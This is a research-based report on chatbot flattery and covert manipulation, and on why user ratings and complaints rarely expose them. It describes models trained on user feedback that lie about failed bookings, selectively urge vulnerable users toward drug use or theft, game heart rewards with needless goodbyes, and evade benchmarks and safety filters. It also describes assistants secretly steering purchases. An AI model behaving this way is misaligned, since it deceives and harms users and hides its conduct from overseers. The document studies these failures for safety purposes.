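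The strongest flattery didn't put people off either. ChatGPT users publicly mocked GPT-4o's praise in April 2025, but that doesn't show that a typical user minded it. If one user in 10,000 found the praise ridiculous enough to complain, a product with 500 million weekly users would get 50,000 complaints, while an experiment with 50 people would almost certainly include none of those users.

The evidence that flattery did harm in these tasks is mixed. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with advice from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version. But 19% of discussions with the accurate version left the participant with a stronger opinion, compared with 26% to 28% with the others. Naveed and Fain report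 no significance test for that gap. It does fit an earlier result by Rathje and colleagues, who, in their summary, found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### True information, chosen to please

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a biased selection of the examples a person sees, and shows mathematically why this would mislead even a perfectly rational person.

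Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. The real rule is "any three rising numbers", but she guesses "even numbers rising by two". A sycophantic assistant offers 4-6-8, 10-12-14 and 20-22-24, which all fit the real rule. But if she assumes that the assistant is drawing examples at random from the real rule, she will treat each one as strong evidence for her guess, because so few rising sets fit her guess.

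Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. Let h be her guess, t the true rule and n the number of examples:

odds of h against t after n examples = odds before × [p(example | h) / p(example | t)]ⁿ

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 possible sets fit her guess and 100 fit the real rule. Each example is then ten times as probable under her guess (1/10 against 1/100), so three examples multiply the odds in favor of her guess by 1,000. If she started out thinking the real rule was four times as likely as her guess, she would now think her guess was 250 times as likely as the real rule. Her only error is to trust how the assistant picked the examples.

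In the accompanying experiment, one group of 105 people used a GPT model with its default behaviour. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, although individuals varied widely. Another group saw random examples of the real rule, including numbers that contradicted their expectations. The people who used the sycophantic chatbots never saw such numbers.

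In Dana's case, the chatbot might describe three real bakeries that opened with little money and flourished, and leave out the ones that closed. She could check every detail and find no mistake. This tactic seems the least likely of those here to produce a complaint, because users would have to know what the chatbot left out to notice it. A company could still find it by asking the same question as a user who hopes for the opposite answer, then comparing the answers.

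### Assistants with a hidden aim

In a randomised trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions about either shopping or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. When people were choosing a fitness tracker, the good option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews. The AI assistant's hidden aim was to sell a $130 tracker that had no reviews and was available only for pre-order.

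Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help the user. The second secretly earned points for steering the user towards the harmful options, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics such as false urgency and guilt. Afterwards, participants commented on the assistant in their own words, without being asked about its motives. The researchers recorded who called it helpful and who mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

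| Assistant | Decisions that switched to a harmful option | Found it helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Shopping: hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Shopping: hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional: hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional: hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

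Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not make it more persuasive. The share of shoppers who were suspicious rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, but with only 38 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. People were less likely to mention a motive when the subject was emotional, which is when a company would most want to hear from them.

Sabour and colleagues take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This goes a little too far, because people can find an assistant useful and still suspect it of having a hidden motive. Shoppers also rated the assistant with tactics significantly less helpful than the neutral one. Participants' comments are better evidence of awareness. Of the 154 people with a manipulative assistant, 23 (about 15%) mentioned a hidden motive, and more may have suspected one without writing it down.

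Only one of the 79 people with a neutral assistant voiced the same suspicion. Even with so few false alarms, mistaken suspicions would outnumber justified ones if manipulation were rare, a problem that classifiers also have. If manipulation occurred in one conversation in a thousand, a million conversations would produce about 150 justified suspicions at these rates and 12,600 mistaken ones, so only about one suspicion in 86 would be right. The false-alarm rate is based on a single participant, so the true ratio could be much better or worse.

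Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the chatbot had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, but was told not to invent facts or deceive. Another had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to manipulate. A third group read cards that also argued for one side, so the study compared the chatbots with biased information rather than with no information.

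On investments, 65% of people who started out against the chatbot's choice switched sides after talking to the manipulative version, 62% after talking to the other version, and 35% after reading the cards. On policy, the explicit instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't significantly change how many people the chatbot persuaded.

Participants then rated the chatbot on a five-point scale. In each cell below, the first figure is for the version with only a hidden goal and the second for the version instructed to manipulate.

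| Subject | Helpful | Balanced and objective | Put my interests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 4.25 → 4.24 | 3.70 → 3.50 | 3.64 → 3.50 |
| Investments | 3.90 → 4.06 | 3.56 → 3.47 | 3.80 → 3.82 |
| Health supplements | 2.71 → 3.16 | 2.48 → 2.64 | 2.73 → 2.99 |

In conversations about policy, people found the chatbot just as helpful when it gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, though they rated it 0.2 points lower for balance. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, that drop is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, too small to notice in any individual's rating. The average balance rating stayed above the midpoint, so people tended to agree that the chatbot was balanced even though it had been instructed to argue for one side.

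The health results are more worrying because people rated the manipulative version as more helpful, more balanced and more concerned for their interests, and it was also better at changing their preferences. The version without explicit instructions to manipulate was duller and more repetitive, which could explain much of the gap. Even so, a company that chose between the two based on user ratings would have kept the more manipulative one.

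The experiment can't show how much a hidden aim lowers people's ratings of a chatbot, because both chatbots had a hidden aim and the people who read cards had no chatbot to rate. Sabour and colleagues' study partly fills this gap because it included a neutral assistant, but it had far fewer participants.

### From noticing to reporting

The experiments by De Freitas, Sabour, Akbulut, and Naveed and Fain measured ratings, comments and intentions, but did not count reports. All three are easier to give than a complaint. A participant can score a reply 67 out of 100 for "I would criticise this" without having to find a form, choose a category or submit an intimate conversation.

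De Freitas and colleagues did see a few unsolicited complaints. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, in a forum for people who take paid studies. The thread drew 25 comments, and a second post received 71 upvotes. People called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one compared it to a former girlfriend. These words fit farewells that beg or restrain the user much better than farewells that hint at one more thing, which is consistent with the ratings. They complained to one another, so a company would find the complaints only if it searched for them.

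*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) used pairs of scenarios, one with a manipulative pattern and one neutral, to study whether users recognised manipulation, how they felt about it and whom they held responsible. These scenarios help researchers learn what people object to once they see it. But a reader judging somebody else's conversation is better placed to notice manipulation than a user in her own conversation, who sees only one version and may want to believe the chatbot.

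People reading the same transcript can disagree about whether a chatbot is being manipulative. When Akbulut and colleagues checked the software that counted manipulative tactics, it labelled 94.8% of clear examples correctly, but on a set of harder cases it matched the judgement of ordinary readers only 57.3% of the time. In a small sample of those harder cases, experts agreed with ordinary readers no more often than chance. A reviewer could therefore see nothing wrong in a borderline case that a user had correctly reported.

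These experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could push the results in either direction. The conversations lasted minutes, so they provide little evidence about influence that builds up over months or about users who tire of praise. Participants were working for pay and may have expected a trick, which would make them more suspicious than usual. But they also had little to lose. Jessie's users said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and might have been angrier if they had needed to leave. For good ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who include some of the users most at risk.

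The manipulative chatbots also had instructions to pursue a goal, while a commercial chatbot may learn to flatter in training without being told to. Instructed manipulation could be cruder and easier to spot. The default version of GPT-5.4-mini is therefore especially informative, because nobody told it to flatter and people liked it anyway.

A warning beforehand, a delay or an explanation afterwards might make people more likely to report. None of the four sets of experiments compared people with and without any of these. Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. came close. Both told participants the truth at the end, in Akbulut et al.'s case with a video and a compulsory quiz, but they collected the ratings first. Asking for the ratings again after the explanation, with a report button on the screen, would have shown how many satisfied users report a chatbot once they know what it was doing. Asking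 a random half of them again a week later would also have tested the effect of a delay, at little extra cost.

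## Training experiments: what happens when user ratings are fed back into the model

It is unclear from OpenAI's April 2025 update how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but researchers can train a model on user approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

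The researchers built four settings. In therapy talk, the user wants approval for something harmful, such as gambling or theft. In booking, the user asks for a flight, a table or tickets. In advice, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In politics, the user asks a question that reveals their opinion. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.

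### One round of training

Many training methods need people to compare two answers to the same question, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one answer. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings.

1. The current model responds to 160 opening situations from one setting.
2. The simulated user rates each conversation from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by how likely the simulated user is to give each rating, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 make a score of 6.
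3. Software ranks the conversations. It labels the top sixteenth (10 of the 160) thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. KTO adjusts the model to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round with new situations.

The rounds went on until user satisfaction stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the version with the highest score, which is the one a company would probably release.

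The labels depend on rank, so an honest reply that scores 5 gets a thumbs-down if nearly all the others score 6. The model's replies vary slightly at random, and each round of training favours the variations that pleased the simulated users, so the model can learn to manipulate people without planning to.

### How the model learned to hide a failed booking

In one booking conversation, a user wants tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant sends a request to the booking system, which returns a database error. The user can't see the error, so the assistant should admit that the booking failed. But the simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error.

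The untrained model behaved well almost every time. Within a few rounds of training, it began to hide the error, and it later developed three tactics. It claimed the booking had succeeded, acted as though it had never contacted the booking system, or discouraged the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

These tactics would produce very different complaints. Someone whose plane ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport, though perhaps weeks after giving a thumbs-up, while someone who stays at home because of a remark about the weather may never realize that the chatbot manipulated them.

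The model also behaved badly in the other settings. In therapy conversations, it encouraged gambling, theft and drug use. When giving advice, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more users made that choice. In political conversations, it agreed strongly with the user's view, however extreme.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people would presumably not give a thumbs-up to a therapist who recommended theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model could read notes about each user, which described the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

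Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else properly. In a version with a 10% minority, the researchers tested the model twice on the same user, a man three days into giving up methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job, with different notes about him each time. When he was described as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When he was described as open to other ways of handling stress, it planned to help him see the danger of relapse.

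Average ratings would hide harm that falls only on vulnerable users. Suppose that after training, the model gives harmful replies to 90% of these users and to nobody else.

| Users | Share | Harmful replies, before → after | Average rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 0% → 90% | 4.0 → 8.5 |
| Everyone else | 98% | 0% → 0% | 7.0 → 7.0 |
| All | 100% | 0% → 1.8% | 6.94 → 7.03 |

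A manager who looked only at the bottom right-hand cell would see a slight improvement. A reviewer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have about a 40% chance of finding no harmful replies. If only 1% of the chatbot's conversations were of this kind, 0.018% of all its conversations would contain a harmful reply, and a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about an 84% chance of finding none.

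The company could expose the problem by breaking the results down by type of user, but only if it knew which types to compare. In a further experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In Dana's case, the cue might be a remark about her father, which nobody would think to sort users by.

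When vulnerable users and other users opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it often failed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. A company would detect this less selective behavior more easily, because it also harms people who may complain.

The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, because the benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference.

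### Why the remedies only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so in therapy conversations the model looked safer while it continued to encourage vulnerable users. This probably happened because the safety examples resembled the benchmark questions more than they resembled a gambler asking for permission.

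The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried versions of this filter that used a plain instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and one that turned removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

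The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, it caught most of the harmful replies. But users still gave the best ratings to the most indulgent replies it let through, and the model learned from these borderline cases to produce worse ones. In booking and advice, the filter often missed the harm entirely. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers had even told the filter that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deception.

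Filtering therefore made the remaining manipulation harder to find. A company that counted false booking confirmations would see the number fall and might conclude that the manipulation had stopped.

Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this either. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Some of it contained explicit plans to manipulate the user, which monitoring software could catch. But written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, and the researchers had to prompt the model forcefully to get more than vague justifications.

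### Objections to the experiment

All the ratings in this study came from simulated users. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulative behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They add that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. They also argue that repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

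This supports the mechanism well but leaves the size of the effect unknown. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much rarer and less consistent than a simulated user's scores, so a real model might need far more data to learn to target 2% of people. It might never learn to do so if those people seldom rate anything.

Llama-3-8B was also small even in 2024, and it is now several generations old. The researchers got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest about three times as big as the Llama model. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but safety training might also be harder to undo in a more capable model, and the study did not test models as large as today's leading chatbots. The conversations were also very short. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm, so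 the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

### Training on real users' hearts

Meta has since trained a chatbot on real users' reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). People could add a heart to a reply from the Meta AI assistant, though only about one message in 1,000 got one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, and used its predictions as a reward signal alongside those for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test with at least a million user messages for each version.

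| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | — | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, whether or not the conversation was over. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users whose messages were unclear.

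The highest weight would produce about 280 extra hearts per million replies but nearly 21,000 extra replies containing "bye", because training on the few replies that get reactions changes how the model writes all its replies.

This behaviour was clumsy rather than manipulative, and the opposite of what companion apps did when they pressed people to stay. Some of the other changes are more relevant to manipulation. The model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The predictor of hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or manipulation, so their results show that training on real reactions can distort a chatbot's behaviour, but not that it produces the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

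The 28% increase is solid, but the 9.7% increase is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. The true margin may be wider, because this calculation treats every message as independent, although one person may send many.

A later Meta project used user reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward signal. They also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used those predictions only to choose good replies as examples for the next model to imitate. This still trains the model on user approval, though more weakly. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, more of it will end up among the examples.

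The project aimed to increase use, and its annotators judged which reply was more engaging, so they weren't protecting users from manipulation either. The main measures of the replies included emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not flattery.

In tests on real users' conversations, the software that predicts preferences put the twelfth version's win rate over its predecessor at 70.7%, but on internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released that version, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a reason for suspicion. A company worried about flattery could likewise investigate any version whose thumbs-ups rise unusually fast.

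### Anthropic's milder result

Companies' preference models may learn from annotators and written principles as well as from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would reward disempowering ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for instance ones in which the user asked Claude to confirm a claim or tell them what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that proved most likely to draw such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each conversation, and Opus 4.5 labelled every answer as disempowering or not.

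In the test, called best-of-N sampling, the preference model scores N answers and the researchers keep the top one. Raising N from 1 to 32 selects more strongly for answers that the preference model scores highly, without retraining anything. As N grew, disempowering answers would become more common if the preference model tended to score them higher than other answers, and rarer if it tended to score them lower.

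Neither happened to any great extent. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one preference model that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them. Even if 90% of answers to a prompt were disempowering, about 97% of sets of 32 independent answers would include at least one that wasn't. The standard preference model often had a better answer available but didn't reliably choose it.

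This result is milder than the users' ratings would suggest, since they gave distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The extra training in honesty and harmlessness may have cancelled out some of that bias. Choosing among 32 answers from an already well-behaved model also has a weaker effect than thousands of training steps, which can produce answers the original model would almost never give. Training of that kind produced the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot.

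The labels were also unreliable. Opus 4.5 sometimes labelled answers differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes gave different labels to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". If a company used these labels as a reward signal, its chatbot could learn to give Dana the same bad advice with that phrase added.

### Ratings given after the outcome

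Many of these problems arise because people rate an answer before they know how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer, such as whether the television they bought has the resolution they wanted.

A simplified calculation shows why this could help. Suppose Dana opens the bakery, and that success is worth +1 to her and failure −1. Let p be the chance of success she believes in after the chat, and q the chance used by the simulator. Then:

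immediate rating = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

average hindsight rating = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If flattery raises p from 0.3 to 0.8, Dana's immediate rating rises from −0.4 to +0.6. With q at 0.3, her hindsight rating stays at −0.4 whatever the chatbot says about her talent. If the simulator is too optimistic and q is 0.5, the hindsight rating is wrong, but the chatbot still can't improve it by raising Dana's hopes. Liang and colleagues make the same argument more generally. The argument holds only if the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's attempts to persuade the user.

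The researchers trained shopping assistants on both kinds of rating, with a larger language model playing the customer. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two assistants. Each participant rated their assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the assistant again. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

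| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is what a thumbs button would capture, and it is practically the same for an assistant that misled customers and one that served them much better. Customers noticed the difference only after they learned what they had bought.

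The improvement may not carry over to subtler manipulation, because nobody can look up whether Dana should have resigned the way they can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, hindsight training lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.667. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose consequences unfold in several stages.

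A company could instead ask real users to rate the conversation again after a month. This would catch failed bookings and regretted messages, but many users wouldn't reply, and those who did might blame the chatbot for bad luck. It would also miss people who never discover that they were misled.

Companies can also look for feedback in what users write. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a chat tool for programmers. Users rated only 0.6% of its replies, in about 2% of conversations, while software that judged the mood of users' next messages could cover about 67% of conversations. This would find many more frustrated users, but it would miss people who enjoyed being flattered, because they would sound happy. Such feedback is also hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on it improved results on one general test of chatbots but not on a harder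 one.

### Whether to detect or to train

There are good reasons to train on user reports. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. User feedback also costs almost nothing and covers situations that nobody thought to test. A company that uses reports only to flag problems has to find and fix each fault itself, and some will go unfixed for a long time.

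The case for using user ratings only to detect problems is stronger where manipulation is concerned. A customer might give a thumbs-down because the assistant admitted that a booking had failed. An employee who reads the conversation will see that the assistant was right and that the booking system needs repair. Training on the thumbs-down alone will make the assistant less likely to admit the next failure. A misleading reward signal can also do more harm than a misread report, because it can change the chatbot's answers to everyone instead of wasting a few minutes of one person's time.

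Thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery, but a company can't make training safe just by ignoring them, because thumbs-down ratings can just as easily penalize honesty.

Companies can get some of the benefits of training without using raw ratings. Staff can confirm a report, write or approve a better answer, and train the model on that answer. Paid annotators can do the same for larger numbers of conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person's weaknesses. Tactics that fool most people can still fool annotators, and checking costs money, but a company needs far fewer checked examples than it has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

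Ratings can also help decide whether to release a model. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the predictor to block versions that users would like less, together with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But always releasing the version with the most predicted hearts would carry the same risk as OpenAI's choice of the most popular GPT-4o candidate. It would be safer to treat a large rise or fall in predicted hearts as a reason to read conversations, and to let people who haven't seen the ratings judge whether the new answers are better.

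## Complaints about chatbots collected outside the companies

Some users of the companion app Replika downvoted the chatbot whenever it made a sexual advance, but found that it kept making them. They then complained in reviews on Google's app store. Other people have written to regulators, talked to journalists or joined support groups. Outsiders can read many of these complaints, unlike the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a company collects, but they seldom see the conversations that prompted them.

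### How 154,315 app reviews became 800 complaints

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected English-language reviews of Replika posted on the US Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They were looking for sexual harassment by the chatbot, which overlaps with manipulation when the chatbot pressures users or exploits their loneliness.

| Step | Reviews removed | Reviews left |
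|---|---|---|
| Collect the reviews | – | 154,315 |
| Drop those under 6 or over 68 tokens (words or parts of words) | 51,730 | 102,585 |
| Drop those that software does not rate as negative | 67,480 | 35,105 |
| Drop those that GPT-3.5 judges not to be about sexual harassment | 34,065 | 1,040 |
| Drop the false alarms that people find among the rest | 240 | 800 |

Before relying on GPT-3.5, two people labelled the same 500 reviews. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. If p is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

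κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.994. Agreement with GPT-3.5 was 0.799. Agreement with the stronger GPT-4 was 0.837, but it would have cost too much to run on 35,105 reviews.

People read all 1,040 reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged and rejected 23% of them. Nobody checked the 34,065 it had not flagged. If 1% of those were real complaints, the study missed about 340. The researchers also dropped long reviews to save money. That may have excluded more of the complaints relevant to manipulation than GPT-3.5's errors did, because a user needs more than a few sentences to explain how a chatbot manipulated her over several weeks.

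Two researchers then drew up 13 codes for what the reviews described. They tried the codes on three successive samples of 80 reviews and discussed their disagreements after each. In the last round, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 across the codes. One researcher then coded the remaining reviews alone. In 317 of the 800 reviews, the user gave too little detail to show what kind of harassment had occurred.

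The category closest to manipulation covers 93 reviews (11.6%) in which the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked the user to pay to continue. The chatbot offered one reviewer blurred lingerie pictures by the seventh message, saying it had "missed" the reviewer. In 177 reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 85, safeguards failed, including downvotes, the word "stop" and settings meant to make the chatbot a friend or brother.

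App store reviews are a good place to look for chatbots that manipulate users into buying something. Users who feel cheated have a reason to post a review, since a bad public rating can hurt the company, and one reviewer also asked for a refund. This study would rarely pick up flattery, because it kept only negative reviews and flattered users are often satisfied.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

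Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The magazine WIRED found at least seven complaints since November 2022 that described crises brought on by ChatGPT, according to a summary by B2B News (2025). One user objected to "emotionally manipulative" language that imitated friendship without warning.

In one of several complaints that Gizmodo quotes, a Virginia user in their sixties reported that ChatGPT had told vivid stories in which assassins were hunting the user and the people closest to them had betrayed them. In another, a Utah parent complained on behalf of a son who was having a delusional breakdown, and said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The son could hardly have filed that complaint himself, but the parent may have seen only part of the conversation and has an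 obvious interest in how it looks.

The file also includes complaints about other problems, such as slow service and missing customer support. FedScoop found that some people had complained about crypto services they confused with Elon Musk's company xAI, which suggests that nobody checks which company a complaint is about before adding it to the file. The FTC says such data helps it decide what to investigate and what to warn consumers about, but FedScoop could not find out whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any particular AI service.

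### Incident databases built from the news

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both collect news reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents by 2024. Its editors classify submissions, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Anyone can submit a report, but four named people had supplied half of the incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

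Little of the harm reaches these databases, judging by one subject where a comparison is possible. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for cases in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They also estimated how many such conversations had actually taken place.

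| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| OECD entries without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |

Most of the OECD monitor's 77 entries repeated the same few stories or discussed the problem in general. Only six of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries were about individuals. Three others described safety tests, and three were broad reports covering many people.

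The number of entries rose steeply while the estimated share of bad replies fell from 60% to about 33%. Anyone judging by the entries alone would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation. The estimates are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. But even if they are ten times too high, the databases recorded only a tiny fraction of the cases.

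The databases' definitions also tend to exclude harm that builds up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one also requires the event to be sudden. Months of nightly reassurance from a chatbot include no such event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion are likely to be under-counted for this reason. Every account in that study came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child.

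The databases also cannot be used to rank companies. Of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined, more are linked to OpenAI than to any other company except Alphabet. But the study covers in detail only companies registered with the US securities regulator, and it cautions that news coverage over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its rivals.

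### Stories from a support group

Allan Brooks is unusual in describing himself as "manipulated". He told The National (*AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis*, 2025) that he had asked ChatGPT about the number pi and come to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a threat to the world. He followed its instructions for three and a half weeks and alerted the US National Security Agency. He says he repeatedly asked for "reality checks" and that ChatGPT reinforced the delusion each time.

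Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Human Line, a support group Brooks helped found, had around 200 members by January 2026. One of its moderators, James, got in touch after reading about the group in the Times. Press coverage can therefore prompt new complaints as well as select among existing ones, because it can help people recognize what has happened to them. A rise in complaints after a big story may reflect this recognition as much as new harm.

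The Human Line Project, the non-profit behind the group, also collects accounts. In March 2026 The Guardian, as quoted by Irish Tech News, reported that the collection covered 22 countries and included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations. The Slop News, a weak source, reports 414 cases from 31 countries. It is unclear how the project checks these accounts, or whether it would count a case twice if a husband and wife both wrote in. People usually seek out such a group only after they or their families have stopped believing the chatbot, and often only after something has gone badly wrong. The collection shows that severe cases exist in many countries, but not how common they are.

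### What a chat log adds

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, asked people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to donate their conversations. Some replied to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project. The Stanford-led team excluded eight non-English logs, logs that its software could not easily read, and logs that showed no sign of delusion. The remaining logs came from 19 people and contained 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

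The researchers began with 53 possible codes and settled on 28, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient or dismissing evidence against the user's belief. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count, and those about self-harm and violence needed at least 9.

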